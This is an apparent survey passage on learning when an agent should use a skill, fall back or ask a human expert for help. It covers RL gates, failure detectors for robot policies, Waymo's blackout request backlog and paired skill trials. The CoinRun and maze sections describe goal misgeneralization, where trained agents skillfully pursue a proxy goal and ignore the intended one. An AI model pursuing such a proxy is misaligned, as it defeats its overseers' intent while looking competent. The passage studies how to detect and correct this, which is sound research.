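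Accuracy alone would be misleading. If a skill succeeds from 5% of states, a gate that never lets it run is 95% accurate, but the skill gets no practice. Bagaria and colleagues therefore also measured the share of starting states from which the skill succeeded. On both measures, the initiation value function and the weighted classifier clearly beat an ordinary classifier, whose accuracy fell during training because the skill improved faster than the classifier adapted. The exploration bonus helped in *Montezuma's Revenge* but was slightly harmful in the four rooms, which were probably simple enough to learn without it.

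In the robot tasks, the agent had to choose how to grip the object and learn how to move it. It chose each starting position with a probability proportional to the gate's score. Most grips worked for the door, so an agent that chose at random did about as well as the others. Far fewer worked for the lever and the slider, and on those tasks only the weighted classifier consistently produced a skill with a success rate above 50%. This agrees with the expense example, where a gate helped little when the skill worked in nearly every state.

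The different gates ended up with similar accuracy in the robot tasks. Success rates were higher when the skill worked from more positions, and the exploration bonus increased the number of those positions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from better practice, and less from the finished system refusing bad starting positions. However, adding the bonus to the ordinary classifier helped a lot with the lever but made results on the door much worse.

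The maze is the most informative test for the question of similarity. An earlier version of deep skill chaining had solved it, but only because its initiation sets used just the robot's location, so a person had in effect chosen which features the gate compared. The ordinary method failed when the classifier received all 30 numbers that describe the robot's state, including those for its body. Both new methods solved the maze from this full state, without a person choosing the features.

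These are small experiments, with four or five runs each, in simulators that can easily return the agent to any state. The initiation value function also requires a clear definition of success. Bagaria and colleagues note that it wouldn't suit a skill such as running as fast as possible, because no particular speed counts as success.

### Comparing the skill with the alternative

A fixed threshold ignores how good the fallback is. Graves, Jin and Luo (2020), in *LISPR*, replace it with a threshold that depends on the state. Their agent has an existing policy from another task, which may be a neural network or a simple hand-written rule, and learns a second policy for the new task. In each state it compares two estimates:

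$$\text{use the old skill if } G(s) \ge \tau(s).$$

$G(s)$ is the total discounted reward that the old skill would earn from state $s$ in the new task, and $\tau(s)$ is the value of the new policy from that state. Comparing them is close to a test of marginal utility. If the expense skill takes 2 minutes on average and working the form out afresh takes 5, the assistant should use the skill. If practice cuts the time for working it out afresh to 1.5 minutes, the assistant should stop using the skill, even though the skill is as reliable as ever. The agent repeats the check at every step, so it can abandon the skill halfway through.

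Graves and colleagues prove that with correct values, the combined agent does at least as well from every state as either policy would alone. In practice the values are estimates, and reinforcement learning tends to overestimate the value of a policy it is still learning, so the agent uses the old skill too little. To correct this, they used the value of the combined agent as the threshold. This worked well in their tests, although the theorems assume that the threshold is the value of the new policy.

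In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a destination without hitting pedestrians. The old skill simply steered towards the destination and often collided with people, so its average score was just under 0.1, where 1 meant arriving and −1 meant a collision. The agent that could use this skill still learned the task within 100,000 updates, while the same learning algorithm took about a million from scratch. A different algorithm with carefully tuned exploration was nearly as fast as the agent with the skill. Graves and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from better exploration, so the tenfold difference is weaker evidence of the gate's quality than it appears.

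### Soft gates

Khetarpal and colleagues replace the initiation set with an *interest function*, which gives each skill a positive number in each state. The agent multiplies its usual probability of choosing each skill by this number, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If it would otherwise be equally likely to choose either of two skills, and their interests are 0.9 and 0.1, it chooses the first 90% of the time. Because the number varies smoothly, gradient descent can adjust it to increase the reward on the whole task, without a definition of success for each skill.

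In a four-room grid, agents with interest functions reached the goal in roughly 100 fewer steps than agents trained with Option-Critic, averaged over 70 runs. In a T-shaped maze, they needed little more than half as much training. But in these tests, the rule for choosing between skills was fixed and gave them all equal probability, so agents without interest functions picked at random. The results therefore show only that choosing a skill by state is better than choosing at random. In other experiments, the agents also learned how to choose between skills, and those with interest functions adapted faster when the task changed.

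In SayCan, a robot system that Brohan and colleagues described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, a language model scores how well each skill fits the instruction, and a value function acts as a soft gate by estimating the chance that the skill will succeed from the present state. The robot picks the skill with the highest product of the two scores. If somebody asks it to clean up a spill, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for relevance but only 0.1 for success, because no sponge is in reach, while "go to the counter" scores 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter first, even though picking up the sponge is more relevant.

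Bagaria and colleagues point out two limits of SayCan's approach. Its skills are already trained, so it does not address how to learn a gate for a skill that is still changing. Its value functions can serve as probabilities only because the designers chose rewards that make this possible, which is a strong restriction because reinforcement learning is sensitive to the choice of reward. If a skill is trained with some other reward, we cannot infer its chance of success from a value of 37. The initiation value function avoids this restriction by learning the probability separately.

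### Recent work on robot skills and safety

Several newer systems predict more than whether a skill will reach its goal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a skill will finish without breaking a safety rule. Written rules give the probability that a single action is safe, and temporal-difference learning estimates the product of these probabilities over the whole skill. If each of ten steps is 95% safe, the skill is only about 60% safe, which a check of the next step alone would miss. The agent then multiplies its probability of choosing each skill by this estimate and rescales the results, as with interest functions.

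In the main test, a simulated car had to cross a city. Half of the trips took place during school time, when pedestrians blocked the shortest route. When the agent learned the safety estimates during training, it committed 87% fewer violations than a similar agent without them and 83% fewer than one with a standard safety penalty. With estimates learned beforehand, violations were close to zero. A single yes-or-no value for school time decided whether the short route was safe, much as the currency decides whether the expense skill works, and the estimates reflected that danger correctly. However, people supplied the skills and the safety rules, and the sensors made no errors.

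*ConditionNET* (Sliwowski and Lee, 2025) trains a vision-language model for real robots to recognize the preconditions and effects of actions, using recorded demonstrations. One of its two datasets contains 406 successful and 138 failed demonstrations of tasks such as pouring, performed by a person controlling the robot arm remotely. The model was better than earlier ones at detecting that something had gone wrong. Collecting failures on purpose is a practical way to get negative examples, which are otherwise scarce, but the failures a person produces may differ from those of the robot's own policy.

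*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) also learns from records of both success and failure, and defines failure more narrowly as a set of states that the robot can't leave with any available skill. A robot that fails to grip a glass can try again, but one that has knocked it off the table can't. A predictor of success would count both as failures, but the decision rule needs to treat them differently because the second is far worse.

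*Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) keeps hand-written preconditions. Its robots receive a precondition for each skill and track a single success probability for it, which amounts to certifying the skill everywhere within the written limits. The robots must then decide which skills to practise in a limited time, which can lead to a problem very similar to pessimistic bias. In the paper's example, one skill leads to a reward of 1, while two others used in sequence lead to a reward of 4. All three succeed 10% of the time, and each round of practice adds 10 percentage points. Practising the first skill once raises its expected reward from 0.1 to 0.2, while practising either of the others once raises the expected reward of the sequence only from 0.04 to 0.08. A robot that looks only one round ahead will always practise the first skill and end up with a reward of 1, although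 18 rounds on the other two would have earned it 4.

Vats and colleagues avoid short-sighted choices by planning the whole practice budget at once. In a simulated table-clearing task, their method switched to harder, more rewarding skills as the budget grew from 100 to 250 attempts, while the short-sighted methods kept practising the easiest one. An exploration bonus that allows only a few extra tries could fail in the same way if a skill needs a lot of practice before it becomes useful.

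Klissarov and colleagues still list changing skills among the main challenges of the field. They warn that discovering useful skills can take more data and computation than solving the task without them, unless the agent reuses the skills often enough. The same applies to a learned gate, since the agent has to collect outcomes for every skill before the gate is useful.

### Does a success predictor still depend on similarity?

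Unlike a gate that stores only successes, a success predictor learns from failures. It can also output a probability, which the designer can use directly in the cost rule. With temporal-difference learning, it can estimate the chance of success from a state even if every recorded run from that state failed. None of the experiments described here compared a success predictor with a similarity gate on the same skill, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

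Training on outcomes still relies on similarity. A neural network bases its estimate for a state it has never seen on the features that state shares with those in its training data, but the outcomes shape which features count. This only works for distinctions that show up in the outcomes. An expense assistant that has processed only home-currency receipts may give the Swiss hotel bill as high an estimate as a domestic one. Even after two failures on foreign bills, the network could attribute the failures to the currency, the length of the bills or the fact that both came from hotels.

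In unfamiliar states, a similarity gate stops the agent from using the skill, while an exploration bonus makes the agent more willing to try it. Either can be appropriate, depending on the consequences of failure. A failed attempt in a simulator does almost no harm and provides data, but in an office somebody may spend 20 minutes undoing it. In the settings where Plaut and colleagues recommend asking for help, the damage may be permanent.

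A designer could therefore add the bonus during practice and subtract it during use. Suppose the predictor estimates a success rate of 85% for the expense skill, which breaks even at 80%, and the bonus is again $0.5/\sqrt{N}$. After 25 runs, the estimate minus the bonus is 0.75, so the assistant falls back. After 400 runs, it is 0.825, so the assistant uses the skill. But receipts are rarely identical, so the assistant would have to count runs on similar receipts, and somebody would have to decide which receipts are similar enough to include.

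## Tests of trained policies under changed conditions

Global certification assumes that a policy that did well in tests will also do well in use. Researchers can check this by training a policy until it masters its tasks, then changing the tasks and running it again without more training. In the best-known example, which used the video game CoinRun, a small change left the agent's abilities intact but showed that it had learned the wrong goal.

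### Running past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well trained agents play levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. It dies if it hits an obstacle, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates as many levels as needed. With enough training levels and time, the agent learns to play all levels of this kind almost perfectly, and would easily pass a certification test on new ones.

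In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on game levels with a coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*: after a distribution shift, the agent stays competent but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Getting the coin and going right always earned the same reward in training, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

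Their formal definition separates this from plain incompetence by comparing two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through the changed environment. $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of that path if something pursuing a goal produced it, averaged over possible goals. $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability under policies that nobody has optimized for any goal. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if its reward is low and, on average,

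$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

An agent that clears every obstacle on its way to the wrong wall meets this condition, but one that gets stuck in a corner probably doesn't.

An agent can have a high success rate without looking for the goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent crossing the level often touches the coin by accident. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. A similarity gate built on these runs would therefore store many successes in which the agent wasn't looking for the coin.

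Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in mazes. An agent trained with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The goal in training was always both yellow and a line, so training the agent for longer on the same mazes would not have taught it which feature mattered.

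### How far wider training helps

Varying the coin's position in training works surprisingly well. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it, although they had never seen one in the other 80%. This is good evidence for certification, since a little variety in training produced a policy that needed no gate for this change.

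Earlier work had concentrated on the number of training levels. Karl Cobbe and colleagues measured its effect in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones, and in some games closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. Larger networks also generalized better.

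Training on more levels can't teach the agent to seek the coin if the coin is at the end of every level. The agent would see new arrangements of obstacles but still have no reason to prefer the coin to the wall behind it. Developers have to vary the feature that separates the right goal from the wrong one, and the amount of variation needed differs between tasks. When Langosco and colleagues widened the region of the maze where the cheese could appear, their agent improved, but it kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large. The CoinRun results suggest that certification works well for changes that developers anticipate, but they provide little evidence about other changes.

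### Why the agent doesn't ask at the right moment

If developers can't anticipate every change, the agent could ask for help when something looks wrong. The ask-for-help theorems assume a distance measure that places such situations far from familiar ones. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried several practical substitutes for this measure in CoinRun. They trained a weak agent with the coin at the end of the level and an expert with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step.

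Five of the methods used the agent's confidence in its next action to decide when it should ask for help. In one, the agent asked if the probability of its most probable action was below a set percentile, such as the 20th, of the values recorded in training. All five methods did better than a policy of never asking. But the agent asked mostly after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and hardly ever when it came across the coin on the way.

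The reason is that an action probability expresses a preference between actions, given whatever the network has learned to notice. In the simplest case, with two actions whose internal scores are $z_1$ and $z_2$, the probability of the first is

$$\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}.$$

If "right" scores 4 and "left" scores 0, the agent goes right 98% of the time. Training raised the score for "right" because going right led to reward. If the network ignores the coin, moving the coin changes neither score, so the agent is as confident as before. It becomes unsure only when it reaches a situation where its learned behaviour stops working.

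Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and measures unfamiliarity by distance from the centre. This is a similarity gate with a learned distance. It barely beat the five confidence measures when applied to the raw image, in which the coin covers very few pixels. It did better on the weak agent's hidden features, the numbers its network computes just before choosing an action.

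But asking at random, at the same overall rate, did about as well as Deep SVDD and clearly better than the confidence measures. Random questions are spread over the level, so the expert can steer the agent before it runs past the coin. With Deep SVDD on hidden features, the agent's questions were also spread out, and Trinh and colleagues found no link between them and the coin's appearance. Without the random baseline, Deep SVDD's improvement over no help would have looked like evidence that it detected the moved coin.

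To find out how much better a gate could be, they trained two asking rules on the changed levels themselves. This gives the rules information that a real gate wouldn't have:

| What the asking rule received | Asked when the coin was visible | Asked when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| Weak agent's hidden features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both rules far outperformed all the realistic methods, but the one that used hidden features did so by asking near ledges, where the coin often was, without tracking the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues infer that the weak agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all, which would be a case of feature collapse. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the behaviour of a second trained system, not from an attempt to read the coin's position from the hidden features. If they are right, no threshold on those features could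 make the agent ask when it meets the coin.

### YRC-Bench: when to hand over control

CoinRun is a single game, tested with one kind of change. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison using a benchmark called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". At every step, a rule called a gate decides whether a *novice* that has mastered its training tasks acts or lets an expert act. The gate's designer has to build it without access to the expert or the test tasks.

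| Tasks | Number | Change from training to test | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, navigation on small grids | 3 | Larger grids, such as 8×8 instead of 5×5 | Policy trained on the test tasks |
| Procgen video games | 11 | Hard levels instead of easy ones | Policy trained on the test tasks |
| CLIPort, a simulated robot arm | 5 | New object shapes and colours | Hand-written program |

The score is the reward earned in a run minus a penalty of $\alpha\bar R$ for each step in which the expert acts, where $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in a typical run of 50 steps, so $\bar R = 0.2$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a run that earns 10 points with 20 expert steps scores 10 − 20 × 0.1 = 8. With $\alpha = 1$, a run in which the expert takes every step scores about zero.

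Since users value help differently, the final score is the area under the curve of results for six values of $\alpha$ from 1/6 to 1. Under this score, never asking beats always asking if the novice alone earns more than about 42% of the expert's reward.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods:

- three fixed rules, which always use the expert, never use it or toss a coin
- asking at random with a tuned probability
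- five measures of confidence based on the scores behind the novice's action probabilities
- Deep SVDD with seven combinations of inputs
- reinforcement learning with the same seven combinations

The reinforcement-learning policies were trained on the test tasks with the expert present, so their results serve as an estimate of the best achievable result. The other 16 methods are the real competitors.

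Setting a threshold without seeing the test conditions is difficult, so Danesh and colleagues simulated the test on the training tasks. They used the novice in place of the expert and a less-trained copy in place of the novice, then kept the threshold that worked best. This method required a rough idea of how badly the novice would do on the test tasks, and they left out environments where they couldn't make the less-trained copy similar enough to the novice on those tasks.

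No method was consistently best, and even the most successful ones came first in only 3 of the 19 environments. Methods tuned by rehearsal came first in 14 environments, and fixed rules in the other five. Tuned random asking beat more elaborate methods in several environments. So in a good share of cases, the best available method ignored the current state.

A few gates came close to the estimated optimum. One confidence measure did so in a MiniGrid task where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, as did confidence measures in Climber, a Procgen game. In a MiniGrid task with deadly lava, a confidence measure and a version of Deep SVDD both came close. On the robot-arm tasks, however, even the worst reinforcement-learning policy beat the best realistic gate by 13.7% to 40.3%.

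Danesh and colleagues investigated the gap by replacing one part of the process at a time. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test conditions made little difference, except in CoinRun and one other game. Replacing the simple gates with neural networks trained on the test tasks produced large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that a threshold on a single number is often too simple a rule. But the networks had seen the test tasks, so some of the gain may come from better information.

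For the reinforcement-learning policies, including the raw observation gave better results in 15 of the 19 environments than using only the novice's hidden features or action probabilities. This comparison did not cover the detectors of unfamiliar states, for which the evidence is more limited. In the lava task, Deep SVDD came close to the optimum with hidden features and action probabilities, and Trinh and colleagues also got better results from hidden features than from raw images.

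Confidence measures significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, mainly in the video games and robot tasks. This is evidence against similarity gates, but Danesh and colleagues ran Deep SVDD with default settings and described it inconsistently. In the main text, the novice yields when a state is unfamiliar, but in the appendix it yields when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold, which would normally mean that the state is familiar. The appendix may only contain a writing error, but if the code matches it, the detector asked for help in the wrong states.

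### Failure detectors for robots

Many recent robotic systems use a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting these models' failures, they succeed up to 80–90% of the time on tasks they have seen, but only 30–60% of the time on unseen tasks without further training. A certificate of reliability based on the seen tasks would therefore greatly overstate their success on unseen ones.

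Failure detectors usually watch a skill while it runs, so the robot can still switch to the fallback halfway. SAFE trains a small network on the model's internal features from successful and failed runs, and the network outputs a failure score. The comparison methods store those features and compute

$$s = d(e, E_{\text{success}}) - d(e, E_{\text{failure}}),$$

where $e$ is the current feature vector and $d$ is its distance to the stored successes or failures. Unlike a plain similarity gate, these distance scores make use of failures.

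The measure of quality is the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, so guessing gives 50%. Averaged over four combinations of model and simulator, the results were:

| Failure score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3% | 67.5% |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | 80.9% | 69.6% |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine | 81.3% | 73.9% |
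| SAFE, simpler network | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| SAFE, network with memory | 82.3% | 77.0% |

On seen tasks, the trained predictors were hardly better than cosine similarity between features. On unseen tasks, the simpler SAFE network led cosine similarity by about four points on average, but most of this lead came from one simulator, where it scored 84.8% against 71.3%. That simulator had only one unseen task for each of two robots. In the other three comparisons, the network's average lead was less than one point, and cosine similarity was four points ahead in one of them. On a real robot with 13 tasks, the simpler network scored highest, and the network with memory scored close to Euclidean distance.

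Scores based on the model's own action probabilities did poorly, averaging between 48% and 62%. As in CoinRun, a policy could assign high probability to its next movement and still be failing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore treats two kinds of failure separately. It detects erratic changes in a robot's planned actions statistically. This method misses a robot that steadily does the wrong thing, so the system also uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing.

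### Learning from successes alone

Recorded failures are often scarce. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built detectors from successful runs only. Their best method, logpZO, trains a network to turn familiar observations into random noise with a known distribution, and flags an observation if the resulting noise is unlikely under that distribution. Although the method involves training, its score still measures how familiar an observation is rather than whether the policy will succeed.

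In 16 comparisons in simulation, logpZO was among the three most accurate methods 11 times. A simpler method, which measures distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres, was among them 3 times. The difference was smaller on real robots, where logpZO was in the top three in 9 of 12 comparisons and the simpler method in 7. The best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robots.

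Other studies disagree about whether a familiarity score is worth training. In SAFE's tests, logpZO did worse than cosine similarity on unseen tasks, even when it was allowed to use failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) found that logpZO gave inconsistent results, while another learned score performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on most tasks. The paper recommends the Mahalanobis distance as a default because it needs no extra training and took 70 minutes to prepare, compared with 153 and 183 minutes for the learned scores.

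Training on outcomes has a clearer benefit. In *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026), SAFE's simpler network reached a balanced accuracy of 76.3% on a standard set of robot tasks, compared with 65.6% for logpZO. On a modified version of the set, SAFE's network reached 89.5% and logpZO reached 75.4%.

### Unfamiliar doesn't mean failing

Xu and colleagues found the main weakness of familiarity scores when they changed the robots' surroundings. They started one towel-folding task with the towel crumpled and a blue spatula beside it, and gave the robot a green towel for a wiping task it had learned with white and grey ones. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most detectors flagged far too many runs, in some cases nearly all the successful ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures. Resetting the threshold with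 successes from the new conditions helped, but this requires running the robot in those conditions before the gate can be used to decide whether it should run there.

*EqC* (2026) aims to avoid needless takeovers by labeling recorded runs only according to whether the robot completed the task, however unfamiliar the scene. *VLA-Scope* (2026) ran a robot policy 200 times under each of several kinds of change. The policy failed in 27.5% of runs with a changed layout and 77.5% of runs with a changed camera. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would stop every run in both groups, including the 145 layout runs that succeeded.

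Suppose a takeover is half as bad as a failure and running the skill has no downside. Under the decision rule, the robot should then fall back if the chance of failure exceeds 50%, so it should carry on after a layout change and stop after a camera change. A gate needs outcomes from both conditions to learn this. Examples helped even with detecting changes. A classifier trained on changed scenes scored 0.945, where 0.5 is chance, while cosine similarity to the nearest familiar scene scored 0.818.

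Failures are easier to predict later in a run. After 10 actions, VLA-Scope's failure predictor caught 60% of the runs that would fail and raised false alarms in 36% of the others. After 60 actions, it caught 71%, with false alarms in under 13%, but by then the robot may already have failed. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore mark when each recorded failure begins and train only on what came before it. This improved early detection on unseen tasks by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative.

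Many detectors also try to guarantee their error rates with *conformal prediction*, which sets the threshold from the scores of successful runs. With 99 such runs and a target of 5% false alarms, the simplest version takes the highest score in each run and puts the threshold at the 95th lowest of these. The guarantee holds if new runs come from the same distribution, and it does not cover missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues require both few false alarms and enough early detections. On unseen tasks, their method no longer guaranteed the false-alarm target, but it met the target in 40–86% of the test runs for which they had certified a threshold, compared with 0–21% for other methods.

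Knowing the cause of a failure helps a robot choose what to do next. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, break a policy's internal activity into features whose names have been tested. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, their system reports that the robot decided to close its gripper too early, rather than that it misjudged where the bowl was. On one model, these named features separated failed from successful runs about as well as the full internal activity (0.991 against 0.988), with half the false alarms.

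### When every agent asks at once

In all these tests, the fallback is available whenever the agent asks for it. YRC-Bench applies a fixed penalty for each step of help, though Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that the real burden of help can vary over time. It varies most when many agents share the same helpers, because an unusual event can make all the agents ask at once.

Waymo's driverless taxis faced changed conditions in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened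 when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars that stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and cites a local report of blocked intersections. Waymo suspended its service until Sunday evening.

Waymo's cars had a procedure for dark traffic signals and mostly used it. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this larger outage, the fleet sent requests faster than the helpers could answer them. Waymo doesn't say how many requests the cars made or how many checks prevented a mistake, so outsiders can't tell whether the checks were too cautious for a single car.

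Queueing theory explains how quickly this can happen. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per minute and the helpers can answer $\mu$ per minute, the simplest model gives an average time until a request is finished of

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

Suppose the helpers can answer 10 requests a minute. If 5 requests arrive each minute, the average time to get an answer is 12 seconds. At 9 requests a minute it is one minute, and at 9.9 it is ten minutes. Above 10, the backlog grows until the event ends. At 20 requests a minute, 300 are waiting after half an hour, and a new request will wait 30 minutes.

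In the decision rule, the fallback term $b(s)$ therefore has to account for the current waiting time, which no single agent's embedding contains. If the threshold is tuned on one agent, or on a quiet day, agents will send too many requests during a crisis. Letting agents take more risks as the queue grows would shorten it, but their skills are also least tested in crisis conditions. A fallback that needs no helper can still cause disruption. Driverless cars generally stop when they are unsure, as Fortune (2025) notes in a second article. One stopped car is a minor nuisance, but many at once can block a city's intersections.

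Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. A car with this information can attribute a dark signal to the outage, so it sends fewer requests. This reduces requests during power cuts but doesn't prevent them from queuing up during other kinds of events.

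## Experiments that run the same task with and without a skill

The robot studies judge a failure detector by whether the skill went on to fail. But the decision to use a skill also depends on how the fallback would have done, since it might have failed from the same state too, or done just as well with fewer resources. A *paired trial* tests both options. Researchers start two runs from the same state, let the agent use the skill in only one, and compare the outcomes. This is fairly easy with language-model agents, since a program can copy a question or a software container exactly.

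### Why a record of successes misleads

*Skill or Skip?* describes a run in a simulated household where the agent had to put a tomato on a microwave. It found the tomato, then called a skill for heating objects, although the task didn't require heating. It put the tomato down, called the skill twice more with nothing in its hands, picked the tomato up again and completed the task after 18 steps, when about 6 would have been enough. In an ordinary log, this run counts as a success for the heating skill.

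Some agents act on records of this kind. *APEX* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that stores a "reuse win rate" with each memory, which is its successes divided by its uses. Each skill has a similar rate, the share of the runs behind it that ended correctly. The higher this rate, the more strongly the system rewards plans that follow the skill. Neither rate measures how the agent would have done without the memory or skill.

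Guo and colleagues work out how large the resulting bias is. Let $b$ be the share of states in which the agent succeeds both with and without the skill, $h$ the share in which it succeeds only with the skill, $k$ the share in which it succeeds only without it, and $n$ the share in which it fails both times. A log of runs with the skill estimates

$$s = b + h.$$

A paired record, scored as in Guo and colleagues' SkillApt gate (1 for a rescue, 0 for a harm and ½ for no difference), has an average of

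$$\bar y = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(h-k),$$

which is above ½ exactly when the skill helps more often than it hurts. The two figures differ by $\tfrac12(b-n)$, so the log flatters a skill most when the tasks are easy.

Suppose one skill changes nothing on tasks that the agent already solves 95% of the time, and another raises success from 10% to 40% without ever doing harm. Their scores are 0.95 and 0.40 in the log, but 0.50 and 0.65 in the paired record. A gate that requires a logged success rate above one half would use the first skill and reject the second, even though only the second helps. In Guo and colleagues' evidence, the model was right both with and without the skill in 204 of 240 states, and the paired score is only 0.533.

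An agent at work can't compare the results of using and not using a skill in the same state, because it takes only one course of action and never sees the result of the other. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A paired trial addresses it by running the same task both with and without the skill.

### One SkillApt decision by hand

SkillApt's score for a new question is $(0.5 + \sum w\,y)/(1 + \sum w)$, summed over the five most similar past questions for the same skill. The 0.5 and the 1 act as a prior of one half. Here is an invented case:

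| Past question | Similarity $w$ | Effect of the skill | $y$ | $w\,y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | None | ½ | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.4 | Rescue | 1 | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.4 | None | ½ | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | Harm | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0.2 | None | ½ | 0.10 |

The weights add up to 1.8 and the last column to 0.95, so the score is 1.45/2.8, or 0.518. This exceeds ½, so the agent loads the skill. If the harmful case had a similarity of 0.45 instead of 0.3, the score would be 1.45/2.95, or 0.492, and the agent would not load it.

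With the threshold at ½, the formula reduces to something simpler. The agent loads the skill if

$$\sum_{\text{rescues}} w > \sum_{\text{harms}} w.$$

The prior and the questions where the skill made no difference cancel out, although those questions still take up places among the five neighbours. A single rescue is therefore enough to load the skill if none of the neighbours is a harm, even when the rescued question's wording barely resembles the new one. A higher threshold would require more evidence, but at 0.6 SkillApt loaded skills less than half as often in the main test, and success fell by five percentage points.

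### The main SkillApt test

Guo and colleagues took ten skills for logic questions and ten for medical calculations. For each skill, they ran GPT-5.6 Terra on 20 questions with and without the skill, using 12 questions as evidence and holding back the other 8 for testing. The 160 test questions involve the same 20 skills as the evidence, so the test doesn't cover skills that are new to SkillApt.

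One baseline was a language model that had no record of past outcomes and decided whether to load the skill by reading the question and the skill. Another used SkillApt's formula but counted success with the skill instead of the paired outcome.

| Policy | Correct answers | Skill loaded | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never load | 131 of 160 (81.9%) | 0% | 856 |
| Always load | 146 (91.3%) | 100% | 1,823 |
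| Language model judges from the text | 146 (91.3%) | 98.8% | 1,812 |
| SkillApt formula, successes only | 146 (91.3%) | 99.4% | 1,815 |
| SkillApt | 146 (91.3%) | 26.3% | 1,189 |

The token counts exclude the 1,901 tokens per question that the judging model used to decide whether to apply a skill. SkillApt's own calculation needs no language model.

SkillApt and always loading the skill tied at 146 correct answers partly by coincidence. Always loading the skill corrected 18 answers and spoiled 3, for a net gain of 15. SkillApt made 15 of the 18 corrections and spoiled none, so its net gain was the same. A perfect gate would have reached 149, so gating could add at most three correct answers to what global certification achieved. Its main remaining benefit was to reduce computation, and SkillApt used 35% fewer tokens than always loading.

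A designer who cared only about correct answers would have no reason to prefer SkillApt here. The case for it depends on the cost of loading skills, which its formula ignores by counting every tie in correctness as ½. Of its 42 loads, 25 made the answer more expensive without changing whether it was correct.

### The same evidence without similarity

Guo and colleagues also tested two versions that kept the paired outcomes but removed the similarity search. One averaged the first five recorded outcomes for the skill, and the other averaged all twelve. Neither average depends on the new question, so each version makes one decision per skill and applies it to every state. This is global certification based on marginal utility instead of success rate.

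| Outcomes used | Correct answers | Skill loaded | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most similar (SkillApt) | 146 (91.3%) | 26.3% | 1,189 |
| First five | 143 (89.4%) | 25.0% | 1,145 |
| All twelve | 145 (90.6%) | 40.0% | 1,322 |

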